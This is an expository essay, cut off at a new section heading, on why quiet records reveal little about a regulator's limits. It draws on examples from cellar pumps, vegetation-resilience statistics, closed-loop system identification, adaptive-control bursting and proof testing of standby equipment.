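Most of what people know about regulators comes from records not designed as tests, such as a heater's log or a government's history. When the environment is quiet, people can learn a good deal from these records about how a regulator behaves, but very little about the limits of what it can control.

### The smaller of two numbers

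Take a pump that keeps a cellar dry. It removes water as fast as the water seeps in, unless the water comes in faster than the pump can work. The pump then runs flat out and the cellar floods. So

observed output = the smaller of capacity and demand

Suppose the owner doesn't know which pump the previous owner installed. The local shop sells five models, and its sales figures show how popular each is. Over the next year, water never comes in faster than 0.8 litres per second, and the cellar stays dry.

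| Capacity (litres per second) | Probability before the year | Would the cellar have stayed dry? | Probability after the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | No | 0% |
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | Yes | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | Yes | 17% |
| 8 | 5% | Yes | 8% |

The year's record rules out the smallest pump. The other four would all have produced the same record, so their probabilities grow by the same factor, and the 1-litre pump is still six times as likely as the 8-litre pump. The record gives a lower bound of 0.8 litres per second but leaves the odds among the higher values unchanged, and another twenty years like this one would add no further information.

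Statisticians call such an observation censored. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg censors the weight of anyone heavier, because people of 160 kg and 200 kg get the same reading. In the cellar, the weather limits how much of the regulator's capacity can be observed.

A single flood can reveal the pump's exact capacity, which may remain unknown even after a century of keeping the cellar dry. If water comes in at 3 litres per second and the pump levels off at 2 while the cellar fills, the owner knows that its capacity is 2 litres per second.

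A quiet record is no evidence of strength either. If no water had come in all year, the lower bound on the pump's capacity would have been zero, and a pump with a burnt-out motor would have had the same record. To judge how likely capacities above 0.8 are, the owner needs other evidence, such as the shop's sales figures or the label on the motor.

The argument depends on what the record includes. Many pumps run either at full power or not at all. If water comes in at a steady 0.8 litres per second, a pump that can remove 1 litre per second runs 80% of the time, and one that can remove 8 runs 10% of the time, so an owner who logs the running time can work out the capacity on an ordinary day. It is therefore worth checking a quiet record for anything that depends on spare capacity, such as running time or signs of strain. The argument also assumes that demand doesn't depend on capacity, which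 is true of rain but, as we will see, not of burglars.

### Is hidden capacity unfalsifiable?

If every capacity above 0.8 litres per second fits the record, the record cannot refute a claim that the pump could handle 8. That claim is untested, but it can be tested, because it predicts that the cellar would not flood on a night when water came in at 7 litres per second. The claim that the pump could not handle 2 litres per second is also untested, so a sceptic who rejects the first claim for lack of evidence has no better grounds for asserting the second.

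A claim of hidden capacity is harder to test when it doesn't say how much capacity there is or under what conditions it would be used. If someone explains every flood by saying the pump had capacity it didn't use, no flood can count against the claim. People and institutions, unlike pumps, do sometimes hold back under heavy demand, as federal officials did after Hurricane Katrina. Anyone who credits an agent with hidden capacity should therefore say in advance what would make the agent use it, and should count a failure under those conditions as evidence against the claim.

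### Three kinds of quiet

A controlled variable may stay flat because nothing disturbed it or because the regulator cancelled the disturbances. A cellar with a working pump, for example, is equally dry in a dry year and a wet one, but the pump uses more electricity in the wet year. An observer who records the regulator's output as well as the controlled variable can therefore usually tell the two cases apart.

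The regulator's capacity may also stop disturbances from arising. An American president can veto bills, and members of Congress may not bother to pass a bill that they expect the president to veto. A president whom everyone expects to use the veto may therefore hardly ever need it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust what they do to the reaction they expect from someone powerful, who then has influence without acting. In such a case the regulator's output is as flat as the controlled variable, as it was in the dry year. To find the influence, an observer would have to look at the bills that legislators abandoned and ask them why they did so.

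When regulators deter challenges, the strongest may face the fewest tests, so quiet can be evidence of strength. Suppose that burglars try to break into 10% of ordinary houses each year, but only 1% of houses with a fierce dog. The probability of ten years without an attempt is then 90% for a house with a dog and 35% for one without, so ten quiet years multiply the odds that a house has a dog by about 2.6. But burglars can only go by what they see and hear. If a "Beware of the dog" sign deters them just as well, ten quiet years don't help an observer decide whether a house with a sign also has a dog. Quiet caused by deterrence is evidence of capacity only to the extent that the challengers know something about the capacity that the observer doesn't.

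### Friedman's thermostat

When a regulator cancels disturbances before they affect the outcome, it also hides what causes what. Economists know this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. The economist Nick Rowe explains it with a car, in a blog post that Henry Farrell quotes in the Washington Monthly. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver on a hilly road. The gas pedal goes up and down, the car goes uphill and downhill, and the speed stays the same. The passenger concludes that neither the pedal nor the hills affect the speed.

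Both conclusions are wrong, although the passenger has read the data correctly. The speed is uncorrelated with both the pedal and the hills. The only remaining correlation, between the pedal and the hills, is perfect, and the passenger might even infer from it that pressing the pedal makes the road rise.

The passenger can't use regression to find the pedal's effect. Regression would estimate that effect while holding the slope fixed, so the driver would have to press the pedal by different amounts on the same slope, which a good driver never does. Suppose the driver presses 2 notches for every degree of slope. The speed stays constant if a notch adds 5 km/h and a degree takes away 10, if a notch adds 1 km/h and a degree takes away 2, or if neither has any effect. The data fit all three cases equally well.

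Rowe adds that watching a clumsy driver doesn't solve the problem, because the variations in speed then reflect the driver's mistakes. A driver who underestimates hills presses the pedal on the way up, but not far enough. The car is then slowest when the pedal is furthest down, and the passenger may conclude that pressing the pedal slows the car.

The exception is a hill so steep that the driver floors the pedal and the car still slows down. Rowe thinks this confirms that the pedal works, because the driver evidently wants to press it further and can't. It is also the only point in the journey when the passenger sees the limit of the car's ability to hold its speed.

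Farrell applies the idea to election campaigns, which also respond to changing conditions. Their efforts often cancel out, so it looks as if campaigns don't matter. An observer who notices that losing campaigns tend to use a certain tactic may blame incompetence, when the tactic was the best one available in a bad year. This explanation is plausible, but it could excuse any losing campaign, so it needs separate evidence that the year was bad.

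One objection is that Rowe begs the question by relying on our prior knowledge that the pedal affects a car's speed. A scientist who had only the data from the journey would say that the speed is always 100 km/h and that there is no evidence of anything influencing it. It would be circular to answer this scientist by assuming that the pedal works. If earlier data showed that it works, one could cite those data without mentioning the thermostat.

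The objection is correct that a constant speed is not evidence that the pedal works, but Rowe's argument needs only the weaker claim that it is not evidence against the pedal working. Describing one possible car in which the speed is constant and the pedal works is enough to show that the passenger's inference is unsafe. Rowe does not have to prove that the actual car is like this. The scientist's constant fully describes the speed during the journey, but it cannot be used to predict what would happen if the driver's foot came off the pedal.

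Friedman, writing about central banks and inflation, cited data from an earlier period when control was poor. By Rowe's reasoning, this works only if the policymakers of that period moved their instrument for reasons unrelated to the disturbances. If they responded to the disturbances, but too weakly, the data could make the instrument seem to have the opposite of its real effect.

### Causes without correlations

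Statistical methods for inferring causes from correlations usually assume faithfulness, which roughly means that causally related variables are correlated. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that control systems routinely violate this assumption.

Kennaway simulated a very simple controller. The controlled variable is the sum of the controller's output and a disturbance. The controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error, which is the gap between the target and the controlled variable. The disturbance drifts randomly over about a second, while the controller settles in about a hundredth of a second, so control is good: the disturbance varies 23 times as much as the error. A run of 1,000 seconds gave these correlations:

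| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero here, because unrelated signals of this kind often correlate that strongly by chance. By that standard, the controlled variable correlates with neither the disturbance nor the output, though it is directly causally linked to both. The disturbance and the output correlate almost perfectly, even though the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable.

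The first row is zero because, with a fixed target, the controlled variable moves with the output's rate of change (with the sign reversed), and a quantity that ends where it started has zero correlation with its own rate of change. Such a quantity passes the same values on the way up and on the way down, so collecting more data doesn't help.

More careful measurement may not help much either. In the simulation, the output and the disturbance add up exactly to the controlled variable, so an observer who measured both perfectly could see the connection. Kennaway then added a second disturbance that the observer can't measure, and gave it a tenth of the total variance. The correlation between the controlled variable and the sum of everything measurable dropped from 1 to 0.13, because the unmeasured disturbance was still about seven times as large as the deviations that the controller let through.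 This problem gets worse as the controller improves, because the deviations get smaller.

These results come from simulations, and Kennaway leaves open how badly the effect affects real data sets. The suggested remedy is to disturb the system deliberately and look for a variable that stays constant when the disturbance should change it. The system has to be able to handle the disturbance, so this test can show that a regulator is present but not how strong it is.

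Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, argues that we should expect failures of faithfulness to be common in homeostasis, where a system keeps a quantity roughly constant despite outside fluctuations. Philosophers have usually discussed failures in which two causal paths happen to cancel. For example, exercise burns calories but also makes people hungry, and if they eat back exactly what they burned, exercise has no net effect on calories. Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation is a fluke, since the slightest change in either effect would spoil it. Weinberger argues that this reply doesn't work for homeostasis, because feedback brings the quantity back over a wide range of conditions.

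Weinberger's main example is the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. A brief change in the engine's workload alters its speed at first, but once the engine has settled, its speed no longer depends on that change.

Kennaway concludes that methods that require faithfulness cannot be applied to control systems. Weinberger thinks causal inference is safe as long as each model describes the system at the right time scale. A model of the next few seconds should include the effect of a brief change in workload, while a model of the long run should leave it out. On this view, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat is not a cause of the room's long-run temperature. Weinberger also suggests that failures of faithfulness make causal inference possible,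 because they keep every small event from affecting everything else.

This seems right for someone who wants to know what happens in normal conditions. It is less helpful for someone who wants to know the regulator's capacity, because the long-run model is accurate only within the regulator's range and doesn't include where that range ends. For example, on a summer day the heating is already off, so the thermostat can't turn it down to offset the oven's heat, and the oven does warm the room for as long as it is on.

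### What small errors reveal

An engine with a Watt governor settles at a slightly different speed if its workload changes permanently. Many regulators leave a small error like this, and an observer can use it to work out the gain.

Suppose that a hill would slow a car by 12 km/h if nothing countered it. The car has a simple cruise control, which adds enough power to make up 5 km/h for every 1 km/h that the car is below its target. The error that remains is the effect of the hill minus the correction, and the correction is 5 times the error. So error = 12 − 5 × error, which gives an error of 2 km/h. In general,

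leftover error = disturbance ÷ (1 + gain)

A gentle slope that would slow the car by 1.2 km/h with the regulator off leaves an error of 0.2 km/h with it on. Anyone who knows both numbers can calculate the gain as 1.2 ÷ 0.2 − 1 = 5. With precise enough measurements, they can calculate it as well on an almost flat road as on a mountain pass.

As with the two heaters, mild conditions don't reveal the range. Two cars with this gain leave the same 0.2 km/h error on the gentle slope, even if one engine can make up at most 15 km/h and the other 60.

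This method has limits even for measuring gain. Touchette and Lloyd's work implies that a regulator that adapts may have a different gain in quiet conditions than in rough ones. Some regulators, including Kennaway's simulated one, eventually eliminate the error from a constant disturbance, so an observer has to look at how quickly the error fades. In nature, nobody knows how large most disturbances are.

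Researchers who study natural systems therefore try to estimate the speed of recovery from the fluctuations alone, mostly with two statistics. One is the variance, the average squared size of the fluctuations. It is larger when recovery is slow, because new shocks arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. But Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, point out that stronger shocks also increase the variance. If the variance doubles, the system may be recovering half as fast, or the variance of the shocks may have doubled.

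The other statistic is the autocorrelation, which measures how similar each observation is to the one before:

autocorrelation = e^(−recovery rate × time between observations)

If deviations shrink by half between observations, the autocorrelation is 0.5, and if they shrink by only a tenth, it is 0.9. This doesn't depend on how strong the shocks are, but it holds only if each shock is unrelated to the last. If wet years tend to follow wet years, plants will seem to recover more slowly than they do.

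### A test on the world's vegetation

Researchers can check whether this works by studying vegetation. Droughts and fires sometimes damage it so severely that satellites can track its recovery, which researchers can then compare with the estimate from earlier fluctuations. Climate researchers in Potsdam did this in 2022. They used satellite microwave measurements from 1992 to 2017, which respond to the amount of leaf and wood, in squares roughly 25 km across. After removing seasonal cycles and long-term trends, they searched for abrupt drops and fitted a recovery curve to the five years after each one. They found 11,538 reasonably clear recoveries at 10,620 places and compared them with the autocorrelation and variance of the vegetation.

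Places with higher autocorrelation or variance recovered more slowly, roughly along the curves the theory predicted, and the match improved when the researchers kept only the clearest recoveries. The estimates were somewhat biased, since autocorrelation mostly made recovery look too slow and variance mostly made it look too fast. A later paper from the group, *Global vegetation resilience linked to water availability and variability*, also found that the observed recovery rates and the two estimates gave consistent results across land cover types.

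The choice of controlled variable matters. The relationship was much weaker when the researchers measured greenness instead, probably because a burnt forest looks green again as soon as grass grows there, long before the trees are back.

The study included only places where the vegetation returned to its earlier state, because the theory applies only to these. It would have excluded a forest that drought had permanently turned into grassland. Small fluctuations therefore seem to reveal how fast vegetation recovers from the shocks it survives (its gain), but the study could not show how large a shock the vegetation would survive (its range).

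Using the same statistics to track changes over time has proved harder. Among places with a clear trend, the Potsdam group found that the share with slowing recovery rose from 28% in 1992–2004 to 59% in 2004–2017. But Runge, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Terrestrial Ecosystem Resilience Using Earth Observation Data*, compared the group's map with two others and found that all three agreed about the direction of change on only 27% of the land surface. That is barely better than the 25% expected by chance if gains and losses are about equally common. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the studies covered different periods and one measured sensitivity to the climate rather than recovery.

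In theory, autocorrelation and variance should give the same recovery rate. Smith and Boers tested this in *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density* to find out where the estimates can be trusted. For one common greenness index, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.909 in closed shrubland but only 0.218 in evergreen broadleaf forest, which includes tropical rainforest. Smith and Boers concluded that estimates from optical satellites are unreliable in dense forests.

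Passing this check is poor evidence that the method applies. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026), including Smith and Boers, proved in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* that in a record without gaps, how closely the two estimates agree depends largely on the first data point. The same relationship appears in series of purely random numbers, which involve no recovery.

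Disagreement between the two estimates is also hard to interpret, because missing data can cause it. Liu and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial series of 1,000 points each and deleted some of the points at random. The correlation between the two estimates was about 0.8 with 1% of points missing, about 0.34 with 10% missing, and about 0.2 with 20% missing. Dense forests have many gaps in their satellite records, often because of clouds, so the low correlation there may partly reflect those gaps. This doesn't affect the comparison with observed recoveries, which doesn't rely on the two estimates agreeing.

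Smith and colleagues have since developed a method that handles gaps better. It estimates the recovery rate directly from how strongly vegetation above or below its expected seasonal level moves back towards that level. With this method they found a slight worldwide tendency towards slower recovery in 2013–2025 than in 2001–2012. They could neither confirm nor refute earlier reports about the Amazon, because the greenness index they used barely changes once a forest is dense enough.

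### When recovery speed says something about range

Ecologists care about slowing recovery mainly because it may warn of collapse. In some systems gain and range are linked, unlike in the example of the two cars, where gain carries no information about range. In the simplest model of a tipping point, the state x changes at the rate a − x², where a describes the conditions. The system settles at √a and collapses if something pushes it below −√a, so its range, the largest sudden push it can survive, is 2√a. Its recovery rate after a small push is also 2√a. As conditions worsen and a falls towards zero, the recovery rate and the range shrink in proportion, so someone who watches only the small fluctuations can tell when the range has halved.

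But the observer can draw this conclusion only if they already know that the system has such a tipping point. The pump in the cellar doesn't work this way, since its maximum output is fixed and its response to a trickle doesn't change as demand approaches that limit. Liu and colleagues also mention a case in which slower recovery is harmless. If the system is like a ball in a valley, the valley may have become wider, so that the ball rolls back more slowly but can take a larger push to get out.

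Recovery speed can also be a poor guide to how well real ecosystems withstand shocks. Runge and colleagues found that ecosystems that recover more slowly are more resistant to extreme droughts. This is the opposite of the pattern in a simple feedback loop, where a higher gain means both a smaller error and a faster recovery. Resistance here measures how little the vegetation changes, which is not quite the same as range, the severity of drought it would take to destroy the vegetation. Still, predictions of drought damage based on recovery speed alone would tend to rank these ecosystems in the wrong order.

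## How engineers test controllers and standby equipment

Ecologists mostly have to wait for a drought or a fire, but engineers can disturb a system on purpose. They often need to, because data from the normal operation of a well-controlled process can leave basic questions unanswered, no matter how long the data are collected. In engineering, the regulator is called the controller, and what it regulates is called the process. Identification means working out from data how the process behaves.

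### Three processes with one record

Suppose a controller adjusts a process once a minute, and the process follows the rule

next output = a × output + b × input + noise

The output is the controlled variable, measured as a deviation from the target, and the input is whatever the controller does. The number a is the share of a deviation that would remain after a minute if the controller did nothing, and b is the effect of one unit of input. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with a gain of K:

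input = −K × output

Putting the second rule into the first gives

next output = (a − bK) × output + noise

The record fixes only the combined number a − bK, since the input never does anything except mirror the output. Many pairs of a and b give the same combination:

| a | b | a − bK when K = 0.5 | a − bK when K = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

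In the first process, 90% of a deviation would remain after a minute without the controller, and 40% remains with it. In the third, the controller has no effect, because 40% would remain anyway. With K at 0.5, the records of all three processes look alike, so an engineer can't tell from them whether the controller has a large effect or none. Unlike the passenger watching the gas pedal, though, the engineer can intervene, and raising K to 0.8 for a while distinguishes all three processes.

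Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, work through the general form of this example. They point out that knowing a would be enough to find b, but knowing K doesn't help. Switching between two values of K also solves the problem. Identifying a process with several inputs and outputs this way requires at least 1 + (inputs ÷ outputs) different controllers.

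Some methods give badly wrong answers. If an engineer correlates inputs with outputs without requiring causes to come before their effects, the result for K = 0.5 is −2 units of output per unit of input. This is the inverse of the controller's own rule, and it would be the same for all three processes.

For a fixed linear controller, Gustavsson and colleagues show how to construct other processes that would have produced exactly the same inputs and outputs. A good fit to the record therefore can't confirm that a model is right, so the engineer has to know something about the structure of the process beforehand.

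The controller's own gain is easier to find, because the ratio of input to output is −K whenever the output deviates from its target. But if the output stays exactly on target, the input is −K × 0, which is zero for every K. A strong controller, a weak one and an unplugged one then produce the same record. A little noise in the process therefore helps engineers check the controller.

### How much disturbance is enough

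Control theorists call a record persistently exciting if it keeps supplying information about every unknown number in the model. Oveissi and Goel (2026) give the standard definition in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*. It considers every weighted combination of the quantities that the model uses to predict the next output (in the example, the current output and input), where the squares of the weights add up to 1. The record is persistently exciting if a single window length N and a single positive number α work for all these combinations, meaning that the squares of each combination's values add up to at least α in every window of N steps.

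The example fails this test because, when K is 0.5, the sum input + 0.5 × output is zero at every step. More noise doesn't help, because the controller responds with inputs that keep the sum at zero. Every window must pass the test, so engineers can't rely forever on one eventful week.

Oveissi and Goel simulated a process with six unknown parameters and fed it two sine waves. Each wave provides two independent pieces of information, four in total, so the estimates never reached the true values. When they added random noise to the input, the estimates converged. They stress that a model's prediction error can shrink to zero with or without the noise. The error reflects only how well the model predicts the disturbances that occur, so accurate predictions in a quiet period don't guarantee that the model is right about anything else.

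An external signal isn't always necessary. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković proved in *Informative data* that the noise in the process is enough if the controller is complex enough compared with the model. For models like the one above, noise is enough if the controller uses either earlier outputs or its own earlier inputs from at least as many steps back as the model does. The model in the example uses both from one step back, while the controller uses no earlier values of either, so the controller falls one step short.

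Giving the controller one step of memory makes up the shortfall. Suppose that it follows the rule

input = −0.5 × output − 0.2 × previous output

The previous output now affects the next one by −0.2 × b, which is −0.2 for the first process, −0.12 for the second and zero for the third. Since the engineer knows the 0.2, they can calculate b from the record and then use b to find a.

If the controller stays as it is, an added signal can make up the shortfall, and Gevers and colleagues show exactly how rich that signal has to be. Richness is roughly a count of frequencies, with a constant counting as one and a sine wave as two. A richness of one is enough for the example, so the engineer can move the target from 0 to 1 and leave it there. With K at 0.5, the first process then settles around 0.83 and the second around 0.5, while the third stays around 0. This works only if no other constant influence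 is pushing the output. If the controller has no memory, a process that reaches back three steps needs a richness of three, such as a constant plus one sine wave. With two steps of memory in the controller, the same process needs a richness of only one.

Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues, in *Identification and the information matrix*, explain that engineers have become interested in experiments that reach a given accuracy with as little testing time and disturbance to the process as possible. The best signals for this often consist of only a few sine waves, which may be too few. When a process has several targets, engineers can also reduce the disturbance by applying test signals to only some of them. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, trace the belief that every target needs its own test signal to a 1970s definition that is stricter than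 practice requires.

Meeting the condition on complexity doesn't guarantee useful estimates. In *Conditions for Identifiability Using Routine Operating Data for a First-Order ARX Process*, Shardt and Huang simulated a process like the one in the example, with controllers that had one step of memory and so met the condition. With one of these controllers, most of the estimates were close to the truth, but for a narrow range of processes they became very uncertain, and at one point in that range they were effectively infinite. Shardt and Huang conclude that counting steps isn't sufficient. At the point of failure, two parts of the controller's formula cancel, so it behaves like a controller without memory. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which counts steps only after such cancellations. But when a controller is merely close to this point, its record is nearly useless in practice, even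 though the theorem classes it as informative.

### The price of a test signal

Test signals make a process perform worse during the test. If a controller keeps paper thickness steady, for example, a signal that disturbs the process enough to be informative also makes the paper uneven. In many plants, engineers also can't switch the controller off for a test, for safety or production reasons.

Gustavsson and colleagues argue that keeping the controller on need not spoil an experiment, even though it suppresses the variation that the engineer wants to study, because the usual limit on an experiment is how much the output may vary. Suppose that the first process, with a = 0.9 and b = 1, has noise with a variance of 1, and that the output's variance must stay below 2. With the controller off, the variance is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, so the process exceeds the limit before the test starts.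 With K at 0.9, the controller removes each deviation within a minute and the variance is only 1, which leaves room for a random test signal that adds almost another 1. For simple processes of this kind, they show that combining a controller with a test signal in this way makes the best use of the allowed variance. Choosing the best K requires already knowing a and b, so in practice the engineer starts with a reasonable guess.

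Changing a controller's settings can disturb a process less than adding a test signal. In *MPC closed-loop identification without excitation*, Zhu, Yan and Zhu simulated a process with three inputs and two outputs under a predictive controller, which uses a model of the process to calculate its moves. They first looked for a setting that worked better than the current one, then switched randomly between the two settings for each input. Over 100 runs of 30,000 samples, data from the switching controller gave accurate models, while data from the fixed controller gave poor ones. The output also varied less during the test than before, or at least no more. This is possible only if the original controller was badly tuned, because switching away from the best setting makes control worse.

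One of the usual checks on a model also fails with their method. Engineers often feed the recorded inputs into the model, subtract the result from the recorded output, and accept the model if little remains. But a good controller's inputs mostly cancel disturbances, so the subtraction leaves the whole disturbance, which is larger than the recorded output. Zhu and colleagues show that a perfect model then has an error of more than 100%. They recommend judging the model by the statistical uncertainty of its estimates instead.

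Another way to save is to reduce the test signal as the estimates improve. It is tempting to reduce it as the prediction error falls, but that error can be small while the estimates are still wrong. Oveissi and Goel therefore tie the signal's strength to the estimator's own measure of how uncertain it still is:

signal strength = starting strength × (uncertainty now ÷ uncertainty at the start)^β

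Here β is a number between 0 and 1. They proved that the signal and the uncertainty both fade to zero and that the estimates converge to the true values. When β is 0.8, as in their main example, the signal falls to about 1/250 of its original strength by the time the uncertainty falls to a thousandth of its original value. A larger β means a weaker signal but slower learning. The uncertainty in this scheme can never rise, so the signal never comes back. The scheme therefore suits a process that doesn't change, but not one that wears out.

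### Drift and bursting

An adaptive controller continually estimates how the system it controls behaves and adjusts its settings to match. In a quiet period, its measurements carry little information about the system, and it may start fitting its estimates to noise.

Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, describe an adaptive controller that learned to suppress vibration at the tip of a beam fixed at one end. Once it had done so, the remaining signal contained little information, but the controller kept adjusting its settings. They drifted, and the vibration control gradually got worse.

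Drift can also stay invisible until it causes a sudden failure. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a very simple model of how this happens. With the numbers from one of his simulations, the process is

next output = 1.5 × output + input + 0.9

and the target is 1. The controller doesn't know about the constant push of 0.9. It assumes that the process has the form "θ × output + input", estimates θ as it goes along, and chooses

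input = 1 − estimate of θ × output

If the estimate were the true 1.5, the output would settle at 1.9, because nothing would cancel the push. The output would then be higher than predicted, and the estimator can reduce that error only by raising its estimate of θ. The estimate stops rising at 2.4, where the output is on target at 1.5 − 2.4 + 1 + 0.9 = 1. The predictions are then perfect, but the estimate is 60% too high.

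The controller has become fragile, but the flat output doesn't show it. The controller overcorrects, so a deviation of 0.10 becomes −0.09 a minute later, then about 0.08, and keeps shrinking slowly. With an estimate of 1.5, it would have removed the deviation in one step. If the target were 0.9 instead of 1, the estimate would move toward 2.5, and small deviations would grow until the output swung violently.

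These swings end the burst. They are large compared with the constant push, so the estimator can detect how the process really behaves, and the estimate moves back towards 1.5. The controller then steadies the output, and without the swings the estimate can begin to drift again. Åström summarizes the system as unstable near its resting point but strongly pulled back towards it from far away.

Bursts can also occur when noise gets into the controller's settings. In the simplest random model of this, the output usually stays close to its target but occasionally moves far from it, and if the noise in the settings is strong enough, the output's variance is infinite. Even a long calm record from such a system gives no upper limit on the size of the next burst.

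*Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) found bursts in several widely known adaptive algorithms. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) describes a general way bursts can arise when there is too little excitation, and calculates a lower bound on how bad the worst case is for a wide class of estimators. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) reports that, for one common type of adaptive controller, the settings stay within bounds if the level of excitation exceeds a certain multiple of the largest disturbance. Without that much excitation, some disturbances can drive the settings towards infinity.

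Engineers can therefore keep exciting the system or stop the controller from learning. Paredes Salazar and Goel chose the second option. Their controller keeps a running average of the squared vibration, weighted toward recent measurements, and freezes its settings while the square root of this average is below a threshold. In the beam experiment, this preserved the good control already achieved. The solution is sensible as long as the beam stays the same. If it changes during a quiet period, the frozen controller cannot detect the change until the vibration returns, and will then respond with settings for the old beam.

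### Equipment that waits

A controller in daily use at least leaves a record of its actions. Fire sprinklers, relief valves and standby generators may sit idle for years, and owners can easily mistake that inactivity for a good safety record.

Suppose that 90% of a factory's relief valves are sound and fail to open 1 time in 100, while the other 10% are faulty and fail half the time. One of these valves is fitted to a boiler whose pressure never gets high enough to open it. After ten years, the probability that the valve is faulty is still 10% because, like the pump in the cellar, it has never had to work. If the pressure had risen high enough five times and the valve had opened each time, the odds that it was sound would have risen from 9 to 1 to about 270 to 1, and the probability that it was faulty would have fallen below 0.4%.

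Without such figures from the factory, the owner can still calculate an upper bound. If the valve fails on a fraction p of demands, and the demands are independent, the probability that it meets n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. For a large n, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

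| Demands met without a failure | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

To show that a generator fails to start less than once in 1,000 attempts, its owner needs about 3,000 starts in a row without a failure. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000 or higher, a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time. At one start a week, 3,000 starts would take 58 years. A company with 100 generators could collect them in seven months, but only if it can treat all 100 as equally reliable. Engineers can therefore learn very little from a record of zero failures unless they also know how many starts were attempted.

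The calculation also assumes that the equipment doesn't change, whereas idle equipment corrodes, jams and leaks. Such a failure stays hidden until there is a demand or until someone carries out a proof test, a trial run meant to find it. Suppose that hidden failures occur at a rate λ of 1 in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years, that each test finds any failure, and that engineers repair it at once. The probability that the equipment has failed by a time t after the last test is

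1 − e^(−λt)

An emergency could come at any time between two tests. Averaging the probability over the interval T between them gives

average chance of failing when called on = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

With a test every year, T is 8,760 hours and λT is 0.0876, so the average is about 4%. With a test every ten years, λT is 0.876 and the average is about 33%. For short intervals, the formula is close to λT ÷ 2, because a failure between two tests goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. A monthly test brings the chance down to about 0.4%. If nobody ever tests the equipment, the chance that it has failed is 58% after ten years and 93% after thirty, even though no failure has been recorded.

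Real tests also miss some failures. An engineer might check that a valve moves but not that it closes tightly. If the yearly test misses a tenth of all failures, the missed ones accumulate, and by the twentieth year the chance that the equipment fails when needed is about 19% rather than 4%.

### When testing does harm

These figures seem to favour testing as often as possible, but a test can also take away protection. Suppose that each test puts the equipment out of service for 10 hours. Then it is unavailable for a fraction 10 ÷ T of the time, in addition to the hidden failures:

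| Time between tests | Out of service for tests | Hidden failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 6.0% | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Two months | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| A year | 0.1% | 4.3% | 4.4% |

Weekly tests protect the owner less well than yearly ones, and the best interval is about two months. If tests also wear the equipment out, the best interval is longer. Cold starts are hard on a diesel engine, for example, so daily tests may wear it enough that earlier results no longer describe its condition.

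Attempts to avoid the wear can make tests less informative about real emergencies. If operators warm the engine before each scheduled test, 100 successful tests put a 3% upper bound on the chance that a warm engine fails to start, but in a power cut the engine will be cold. Starting a generator 3,000 times with nothing connected to it provides almost no evidence about whether it can run a hospital for two days. The rule of 3 ÷ n applies only to demands like those in the test, so someone has to argue separately that the real demand will be similar.

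### How far to push

Increasing the load in a test addresses part of this problem, but a successful test gives only a lower bound on range. If a crane holds a test load of 12 tonnes, its limit could be 19, but an inspector would have to load it until it broke to find out. A test near the limit may also weaken the crane without breaking it, so that it can no longer hold the load it held in the test.

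Engineers can sometimes calculate the limit instead, by combining what they learn from gentle tests with a limit that they already know. Suppose that a process is unstable by itself, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, and that the controller's input can't exceed 2 units. Small test signals can show what a and b are. Starting from a deviation of y, the controller at full power leaves 1.2y − 2, which is smaller than y only if y is less than 10. The controller can therefore recover from a deviation of 9 but not from one of 11. In general,

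range = b × greatest input ÷ (a − 1)

This is how an engineer would measure a resource relationally, in Dowding's sense, without pushing the process anywhere near 10. But a small error in the estimate of a can make the range very wrong. If the true a is 1.1 rather than 1.2, an error of less than 10%, the range is 20 rather than 10. The calculation also assumes that the process follows the same simple rule at a deviation of 10 as at the small deviations in the tests, which gentle tests can't confirm.

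Manufacturers of ropes and bolts can break a few from each batch to test their strength and sell the rest, but they still need to know how alike the items are. If they break 20 ropes and all of them hold at least 5 tonnes, up to 14% of the batch could still be weaker than that under the exact form of the 3 ÷ n rule. The owner of a single dam or power station can't break it to find its limit, and has to rely on calculation, partial tests and the failures of other people's equipment.

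## Experiments that reveal unused capacity in living things

Biologists can damage yeast cells to find out what they can withstand, because the cells are cheap, plentiful and nearly identical. A laboratory can disable a different gene in each of several thousand strains and see how each strain copes. Doctors and psychologists have to be gentler with patients, volunteers and rats, and they also have to consider how motivated their subjects are.

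### Genes that seem to do nothing

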